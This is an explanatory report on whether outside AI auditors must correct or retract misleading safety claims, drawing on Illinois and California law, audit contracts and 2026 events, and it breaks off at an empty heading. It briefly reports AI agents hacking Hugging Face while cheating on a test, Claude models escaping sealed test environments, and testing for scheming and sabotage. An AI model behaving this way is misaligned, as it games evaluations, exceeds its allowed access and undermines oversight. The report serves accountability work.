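# Duties of third-party AI auditors to correct misleading safety claims or withdraw

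## Who audits frontier AI developers, and what it means to correct a claim

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make safety claims, which are statements about what dangerous things a model can do, how well its safeguards work, or whether the company has kept its safety commitments. The companies hold most of the evidence for these claims internally, where governments and customers cannot see it, so outside auditors have begun to check some of it. An auditor, in the broad sense, is any outside person or body that examines a developer's systems, practices or claims and reports a conclusion. Many auditors call themselves evaluators, which is the better word when they only test models and do not check compliance with a rule.

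Auditors sometimes learn that a safety claim is misleading. The claim may be false, or it may be literally true but give readers a wrong belief because the developer left something out, picked favourable results or let the claim go out of date. Accountants and lawyers have written rules for handling such situations. AI auditing is a much younger profession, and what AI auditors should be required to do is still an open question, especially when the claim has gone to a regulator and is material, meaning important enough to change a decision.

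### The kinds of outside work

The most familiar kind of audit is testing a model before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in July 2026. According to its *Scheming research* page, Apollo looked for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that nobody gave the model), and compared the model with pre-release versions and other recent OpenAI models.

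Other auditors review a developer's risk report, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low, and assess whether the evidence supports that argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

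Auditors also investigate incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research documented what happened. By early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR was investigating similar events at Anthropic, whose Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems.

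Auditing compliance with a law is newer, and California's scheme, the current example, is still taking shape. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law in 2026 that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should define what counts as an adequate AI audit, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

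Finally, an auditor may work inside the company as an embedded evaluator. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model can do harm inside a company long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model, which a test of the finished product does not cover. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Apollo is to send six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Evaluators' access varies. Anthropic described the access it gives a METR team as employee-like in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), while Transluce described its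 own six weeks at OpenAI as less than that in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

These engagements differ in who relies on the result. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. This arrangement comes close to consulting. METR, by contrast, sometimes tests models without the developer's help. Its *Featured Research* list marks its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership, and its 2025 work on models from DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. An auditor working without the developer's involvement has received no secrets from it and has no engagement to resign from, so the difficult parts of a duty to correct hardly arise.

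### What counts as an audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit more strictly, as a rigorous assessment by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor checks whether the developer's specific safety and security claims are true (a figure for training compute, say) and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They held that no audit fully met this definition at the end of 2025, though they were willing to count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of the lowest grade of audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has since proposed building embedded work around the same core task of verifying or falsifying developers' claims, which would have auditors actively look for false ones.

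The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusion and how much the auditor had to accept without verifying.

| Level | Typical engagement | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, with access through an API and some non-public information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
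| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with deeper model access, internal documents and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; material misrepresentations | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
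| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, down to fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception by the developer. An AAL-3 audit would catch most of it, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a reader who expects the company to exploit every opening would still not rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high. They recommended AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 engagement would cost \$300,000–\$600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

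The audits that are now feasible rely partly on what the developer tells the auditor, which matters for a duty to correct. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's representations largely at face value, so it has to expect that some will turn out to be wrong and that it may discover this after publishing. Even an honest developer and a careful auditor can face this problem, because models and their settings change so fast that, according to the paper, an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

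### How safety claims reach a government

Officials learn of some claims from documents that developers publish. A developer may publish a frontier AI framework, which states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It may also release a transparency report, often called a "system card", alongside a new model, with test results and a description of the safeguards. Developers send other documents directly to an agency. They file incident reports after something has gone wrong, and may send periodic summaries of risk, which can cover models that only their own staff use. A developer may also send officials the audit report itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend that outsiders get a summarised or redacted version, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full text.

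On all of these routes, the developer sends the information. A regulator may therefore see an auditor's findings only in the developer's paraphrase, and the auditor may never see a confidential filing that mentions its work. The developer also chooses what to pass on. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

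### Whose statement is wrong, and what the auditor can do

The source of a misleading statement matters a good deal, and it may be the auditor's own report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, gives METR's main conclusions about risk but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers cannot rework the analysis themselves, so they have to trust METR and rely on it to tell them if a conclusion stops holding.

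The misleading statement may instead be the developer's account of the auditor's work, which developers routinely give. When METR's assessment came out, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had enjoyed complete independence, that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic had "redacted a lot". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. His account of the redactions agrees with METR's. Such accounts more easily mislead by omitting a limitation. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early caveat that the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, still had to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities. Without that caveat, the statement "outside experts tested GPT-4" would be true but misleading. A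 company would also mislead if it presented a good result for its flagship model as a verdict on everything it runs.

An auditor may also learn that a developer's statement is wrong when the auditor did not make the statement and it does not describe the auditor's work. This happened in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's February risk report had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to establish that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The report stated that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic had disclosed that five employees at first answered otherwise and that it had gone back to them, but outsiders did not know that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR this in correspondence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section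 in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the published sentence "not accurate" and rated the problem as significant, meaning that the error added real uncertainty without affecting the report's key conclusion. METR accepted that conclusion based on other evidence.

An auditor in any of these positions has four possible responses. It can correct or retract its own report, advise the developer to correct its own statement, resign from the engagement, or tell the regulator. Retracting a report means declaring that nobody should rely on it any longer. People use "withdraw" both for retracting a report and for resigning, though an auditor can do either without the other. In the survey case, METR advised the developer. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, then prepared an updated review, expecting Anthropic to fix the sentence. An appendix to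 the updated review explained which criticisms METR had removed and why, so there is a public record of the advice.

| Misleading statement | Correct or retract own report | Advise the developer | Resign | Tell the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own report | The natural remedy | Needed so that the developer stops passing on the old version | Seldom needed, unless the developer obstructs the correction | Needed if the regulator holds the old version |
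| The developer's account of the auditor's work | Useful if unclear wording in the report invited the error | The natural first step | An option if the developer goes on using the auditor's name | Possible by disowning the account, often without new detail |
| Another statement by the developer | Needed only if the report relied on that statement | The natural first step | An option if the developer refuses, though the auditor then loses its view of the company | The most contested response, since it may disclose the developer's confidential information |

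The argument for a duty is easiest to make in the top row, because the auditor wrote the report, readers rely on the auditor's name, and announcing only that the report no longer stands reveals almost nothing confidential. Readers also rely on the auditor's name when they read a developer's account of the audit. The auditor can tell when its findings have been distorted, so its silence looks like assent. But the developer wrote the account, and correcting it fully could mean revealing passages that the developer had redacted from the report.

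Most of these reasons do not apply to the developer's other statements. No reader relied on the auditor's word for them. The auditor has usually seen only part of the company, and a statement that looks false may have an explanation in a part it did not see. It may also have promised to keep what it learned confidential. A contract described in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The auditor may also lose its access if it speaks up. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they must be careful if they hope to be invited back. But the auditor may be the only outsider who knows that a statement is false. For example, no regulator could have discovered from Anthropic's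 risk report that one employee had never answered the question.

The boundary between the auditor's report and the developer's other statements is also less firm than it appears in the table. An AAL-1 auditor bases its conclusion largely on what the company has told it. If the conclusion depended on a statement that proves false, the auditor's own report is now misleading too. The auditor can correct that report without deciding whether it should police everything else the developer tells a government.

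## What AI laws and auditors' own codes now require

In 2026, Illinois and California enacted three statutes that regulate AI auditors. None of them expressly requires an auditor to correct or retract a report it has already issued, to resign, or to tell a regulator that a developer has misled it. Illinois comes closest, because an auditor there may have to state in its annual report that the developer made a misleading statement. California has authorized a state agency to add conduct rules for auditors, which could include a duty to correct.

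### Illinois: an annual audit that may cover the developer's honesty

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The law puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as companies with more than \$500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with "the requirements of this Section". The enacted version, Public Act 104-0538, keeps the audit wording of the engrossed text, an earlier official version of the bill.

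Section 10 requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, to publish a transparency report with each new model, and to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from models that their own staff use. Subsection (f) bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over \$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

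Subsection (f) is one of the requirements of Section 10, so read literally, the Act requires the auditor to judge whether the developer has been truthful. Law firms have described the scope of the audit more narrowly, and the wording gives some support to both readings. The drafters wrote "this Act" when they meant the whole statute, so they probably chose "this Section" deliberately. But much of what the auditor must report concerns internal controls and compliance processes. Section 17, which lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead, describes the equivalent audit as one of catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, and does not mention truthfulness. Incident reporting is not in Section 10, which suggests that the drafters did not settle the scope very carefully. The first audits are not due until 2028, so nobody has yet had to choose between the readings.

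On the literal reading, the audit would cover most of the ways safety claims reach a government, including the periodic summaries to the emergency management agency. It would also cover what a developer says about outside testing, because the transparency report must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in the risk assessments. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer filed incident reports on time, since that duty is in Section 15, but a misleading statement about catastrophic risk in an incident report would still violate Section 10.

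The ban exempts a developer's statements if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest and reasonable mistake is therefore not a violation, and the auditor would have no deviation from the law to report, even if officials were still relying on the mistake. If the auditor tells the developer about the mistake and the developer then repeats the statement, the developer will find it much harder to argue that it acted reasonably or in good faith. However, the Act does not require the auditor to give any advice outside its report.

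Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included an inaccurate sentence about the employee survey, although the report's conclusion still held. An auditor working under the Illinois Act would have to decide whether such an error was material and whether Anthropic had reasonable grounds for the sentence when it published it. An auditor who only tests models could not answer the second question, because it depends on what the company knew at the time.

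### How the Illinois report reaches the state

The auditor does not send its report to the state. The Act sets out a route that runs through the developer:

1. The developer gives the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality.
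2. The auditor produces a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10. The report describes any material deviations, explains them, and gives any recommendations for improving the developer's compliance processes. It also covers the audit's methods and the auditor's conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.
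4. The developer keeps an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

If a developer has made a misleading statement, the auditor's finding would probably appear in the second step as a material deviation. In the third step, the developer decides what to redact. It may redact only for certain reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe each redaction and justify it as far as those reasons allow. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act again entitles them only to a redacted version. The drafters seem to have expected that the state would sometimes hold more, since they exempted unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by officials from freedom-of-information requests. However, no provision requires the auditor to supply either.

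The Act also has no provision for an auditor that discovers a problem after signing. The auditor could wait for the next annual audit, but a misleading report might then stay on the developer's website and in the Attorney General's files for most of a year. The auditor could also send the developer a corrected report. Arguably, the 30-day deadline would then start again, because the developer would have received an audit report, but the text does not settle this. The Act does cover other corrections. Developers may amend an incident report when they learn more, and they face a daily penalty if they fail to correct false information in the disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts.

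The Act has no rule on resignation either. But the developer must have an audit every year, so if an auditor leaves before finishing, the developer has to find a replacement or face a penalty. An auditor has much less leverage if the developer hired it voluntarily.

The Act has only one channel that an auditor might use to go directly to the state. Members of the public, and presumably auditors, can report a critical safety incident. The definition covers, for instance, a loss of control over a model that causes injury, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert its monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A misleading statement by the developer does not qualify, so the auditor could at most report an incident that the developer had concealed.

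### AB 1405: conduct rules for registered auditors

California's two laws became chapters 178 and 179 of the state's statutes on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to have an audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text and drafting history of the first, which sets up a public registry and regulates anyone who performs a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer follows its published framework would seem to qualify. Apollo Research's test of a new model for scheming probably would not, and METR's investigation of an incident might not either. The law may therefore leave out much of the outside work on frontier models.

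A registered auditor must give the developer a report with the audit's results and supporting documentation. The report must describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. It must also state whether the developer has followed the internal safety standards within the audit's scope and disclose any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. An auditor who found that a framework did not match actual practice would have to tell the developer and would normally suggest a remedy. This is fairly close to a duty to advise, but the remedy might only be to change the practice, and the law does not require the auditor to propose correcting what the developer has already told a regulator.

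Under AB 1405, the auditor's report goes only to the developer. The law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to a state agency. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, must publish information about the auditors but not their findings. Its complaints channel is for misconduct by auditors, so an auditor could not use it to report a developer.

The one duty to correct in AB 1405 applies to the registry of auditors. When a change materially affects the accuracy or completeness of the information that the agency publishes about an auditor, such as its business description or certifications, the auditor has 90 days to send an update. AB 1405 has no similar rule for audit reports. The closest general standard, section 11549.83(f)(1)(E), requires auditors to exercise objective and impartial judgement in planning and conducting an audit and in reporting its findings.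 An auditor who knowingly leaves a wrong report in circulation has arguably failed to be impartial. However, the provision lists only planning, conducting, preparing and reporting, so the auditor could reply that its duty ended when it delivered the report.

The agency can close this gap. Under section 11549.83(f)(1)(G), registered auditors must comply with any additional professional standards that the agency adopts on independence, objectivity, integrity, competence or professional conduct. A rule requiring an auditor to correct a report it knows to be misleading would fit easily under integrity or professional conduct. On the same basis, the agency could probably require auditors to resign or to escalate the problem to the developer's board. A duty to give a regulator the developer's confidential information would be harder to justify as a standard of professional conduct, and a developer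 might challenge it on the ground that only the legislature can impose such a duty.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms could satisfy such a rule by following their own profession's rules, because under AB 1405 they then count as meeting all the conduct standards, including any the agency adds. The profession's rules are the California Accountancy Act, the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the AICPA's attestation standards, which govern reports on someone else's claims. If the agency wrote a strict correction rule, a specialist nonprofit would have to obey it, while an accounting firm auditing the same developer would follow the accountants' rule. The agency could avoid creating two different duties by basing its rule on the accountants' one. If it adopts no rule, accountants will be the only registered auditors whom AB 1405 ties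 to a detailed professional code.

The law bars an auditor from conducting a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity, or if it would have to evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the developer. If either problem came to light during the audit, the auditor would presumably have to stop. The law does not list a developer's dishonesty as a ground for barring an audit. According to the drafting history reproduced by CalMatters, earlier versions barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The enacted text has no such ban, which leaves disclosure to contracts and other law.

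### SB 813: criteria for independent verification organizations

California's second law creates a higher status for some auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an independent verification organization (IVO) is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. When the agency writes the criteria for this status, it must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and identify suitable methods, has enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it assesses, as well as how it manages conflicts of interest. The list does not include an applicant's policy on correcting its reports, but the law calls these criteria a minimum, so the agency could add a criterion on corrections.

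The law also requires the agency to consider existing standards, including those of auditing organisations and of AI auditors themselves, and to align its criteria with professional audit standards where practicable. This gives the agency a good reason to adopt an existing correction rule from accounting. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, and in doing so must consider material misrepresentation in audit reports. An IVO that refused to correct a report it knew to be false would therefore risk suspension, although it is unclear from the text whether a statement that was true when the IVO made it can later become a misrepresentation.

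Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to the information in its application, as well as any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to include the IVO's findings about developers, so a state official could read several years of these reports without learning that a company had misled the public.

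An early version of SB 813 came much closer to a duty to retract. It would have created private certifiers of AI models and applications and required them to decertify any model or application that did not meet their requirements. A public certificate needs such a rule because people keep relying on it until someone cancels it. When the legislature replaced certification with a designation for the auditor, it also dropped the duty to decertify. Audit reports also stay in circulation after the auditors have finished their work, but the final law has no equivalent rule for them.

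SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom moved these deadlines to 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027 through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). AB 1405 still bars unregistered auditors from covered audits starting on 1 January 2029, so for about a year auditors will be able to register without having to. The conduct rules apply to registered auditors, so those who wait to register can avoid the rules during that time. The agency will have its earliest opportunity to write a correction rule when it develops the IVO criteria due in May 2027.

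### California's recommendations of November 2026

The same executive order told the Government Operations Agency to submit recommendations for new legislation by 16 November 2026. Two of the order's four questions concerned auditors directly. Newsom asked whether large developers should have to host IVOs in their labs for periodic audits, and whether someone independent should have to verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file. The other two concerned a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test regularly, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report.

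The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on the day it was due, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu Agency. Newsom announced it two days later and named four experts who had advised on it: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. His announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes a system in which the state sets baseline standards and companies must undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. None of this is binding until the legislature acts, and its members can introduce bills from 7 December.

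A California proposal would change the auditor's position more than anything in the laws already enacted. It would require licensed IVOs to give state regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News reports. In Illinois, by contrast, a finding that the developer had misled the public would reach officials only after the developer had reviewed it. Because sending findings to the state would be routine under the California proposal, the auditor would also not have to decide whether the developer's conduct was bad enough to justify breaking a confidence. Depending on the drafting, however, the duty may not cover a false statement that the auditor notices outside the scope of its assessment or discovers after the assessment ends.

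The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, who now hire their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, a staff member at METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. State assignment would weaken that pressure, since an auditor who criticised one developer could still expect work. An auditor appointed by the state would presumably also have to notify the state if it resigned, and officials could ask why.

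Other recommendations would have the state license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and it could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. Existing protections for AI whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees, and developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

### Laws and pledges that mainly address developers

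California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Outside auditors can help verify those claims, but Newsom's question in September about mandatory verification concerned going further than SB 53. For now, a developer in California can file its safety documents without having an auditor check them.

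New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, also places its main duties on developers. WTTW News describes the Illinois law as modelled on similar bills in California and New York. Illinois went further by requiring an annual audit. The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models likewise apply to the companies that provide them, and the safety and security chapter of the Act's Code of Practice sets out how those companies can comply.

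California Governor Newsom's order cites inaction by Congress, and he calls the predominant approach in Washington voluntary. The White House Accord of September 2026 is an example. A voluntary accord can lead a company to hire an auditor, but it gives the auditor no legal duty to the government. The pending federal bills will impose no duties on auditors unless Congress passes them.

### Codes that auditors write for themselves

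Auditors can also bind themselves through codes or standards written by bodies such as the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, the AI Evaluator Forum and ForHumanity. A rule on correction or resignation in such a code would bind only auditors who had joined the body or adopted the code, and the usual sanction would be expulsion. The codes are more important than this limited reach suggests, because all three statutes refer to standards written outside the legislature.

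Illinois requires auditors to work consistently with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". "Generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from financial auditing, where the standards include rules on facts that an auditor discovers after issuing a report. This is the best textual argument that Illinois auditors already have a duty to correct. But the Act applies the standards to how auditors "conduct audits", and a court might hold that an audit ends when the report is signed. The Act also does not name a particular set of standards, and rules about financial statements do not translate directly into rules about, say, a model's ability to help build a weapon. The argument would be easier to make if most AI auditors had adopted a correction rule, because "best practices" could then refer to that rule.

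AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards appropriate to the system, where these are available. A code with a handful of signatories would hardly count as widely recognised. Auditors must also file a standard operating procedure that cites the standards they apply, and the agency will publish it. A regulator deciding how far to trust an audit could therefore check whether the auditor had adopted a code with a correction rule. An auditor who cited such a code and then ignored it would struggle to defend itself against a complaint.

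Under SB 813, these codes could shape legal requirements even more directly, because the agency must consider standards published by AI auditors when it decides who qualifies as an IVO. A well-drafted correction rule could become a condition of designation as early as 2027, before any audit under the Illinois law is due.

The table compares the enacted laws and the California recommendations on the four responses open to an auditor.

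| Law or proposal | Correct or retract own report | Advise the developer | Resign | Tell the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No express duty; arguable from the reference to auditing standards | Partly: the annual report must describe material deviations and give any recommendations | No duty | No direct duty; the developer sends the state a redacted report |
| California AB 1405, auditors who are not accountants | No express duty; the agency could add one | Partly: the report must suggest measures for deficiencies, if appropriate | Only if a conflict of interest impairs independence or the auditor would be evaluating its own work; the agency could add more | No duty; the report goes to the developer |
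| California AB 1405, licensed accountants | As their professional standards require | As their professional standards require | As their professional standards require | As their professional standards require |
| California SB 813, IVOs | No express duty; the agency could make it a criterion for designation | No duty | No duty | Annual report on the IVO itself, not on its findings |
| California recommendations, not yet law | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill | IVOs would give regulators unredacted findings |

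## Before the audit: contract terms and independence

An auditor can correct a misleading safety claim only if it learns of the claim, is allowed to speak about it and can afford to resign. State laws so far leave most of these conditions to the contract, which the auditor signs before it knows what it will find. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts that the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

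### The pledges of September 2026 and what followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge on 12 September and promised "employee-like access". That month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter on what independent evaluation requires. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. They suggested that developers admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff.

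Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, as an early embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work directly, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own money.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce gave less than Altman had promised. The blogger thezvi welcomed them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but pointed out that the engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator with that scope could easily miss a false claim about compliance. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State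 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### What the auditor can see

An auditor needs to see any statement that describes its work before the developer files or publishes it. Otherwise a regulator may act on a distorted account without the auditor knowing. The contract must specify whether this right of advance review covers only public documents, such as system cards, or confidential filings too. The right could also extend to every safety claim within the audit's scope, but the auditor would then be checking much of what the developer tells the government. Urgent incident reports need an exception, because a developer shouldn't miss a legal deadline while it waits for comments. The developer could instead send the auditor a copy when it files the report.

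The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contain no such right, but they give OpenAI the right to review what the tester writes. The excerpts are illustrative, so the full agreements may include other terms.

The auditor also needs access to staff, since documents often do not show how the company arrived at a claim. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows such conversations but controls them closely:

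- OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may speak to about confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.
- If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.
- Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

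The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee's casual remark may be wrong. But an employee whom OpenAI has not selected cannot tell Apollo that a filing is false without the company finding out. A contract that let the auditor choose whom to interview and keep the names confidential would solve this. The developer could still ask the auditor to corroborate anything before publishing it.

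Time also limits what an auditor can see. OpenAI first gave the three researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face incident two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. An auditor in this position will find it hard to say with confidence that a developer's statement is false.

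A vague scope can cause disputes even after both sides have signed. In early December, Apollo's Alex Meinke complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering only part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how serious the restriction is. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

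The contract should protect an auditor's right to report that it reached no conclusion. If the contract required a conclusion, the auditor might have to issue a weak one that it would later need to retract. Apollo Research used this option in February 2026, when it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees will speak frankly to an auditor only if they think it is safe. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carried NPR's report.

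Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company didn't tell him what he had done wrong, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor how AI agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

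OpenAI said an investigation found that all three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns and promised to keep working with outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not explain the violations more specifically.

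The public record does not show whether OpenAI punished people for helping an auditor, as the researchers' account implies, or whether three employees who worked on safety broke rules on sensitive information that the company considered clear, as OpenAI's account implies. The effect on an auditor may be similar either way, because the researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An audit contract could reduce that fear by stating what employees may share with the auditor and barring the developer from punishing anyone who stays within those limits. Such a clause would also help the developer protect its secrets.

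### What the auditor can publish

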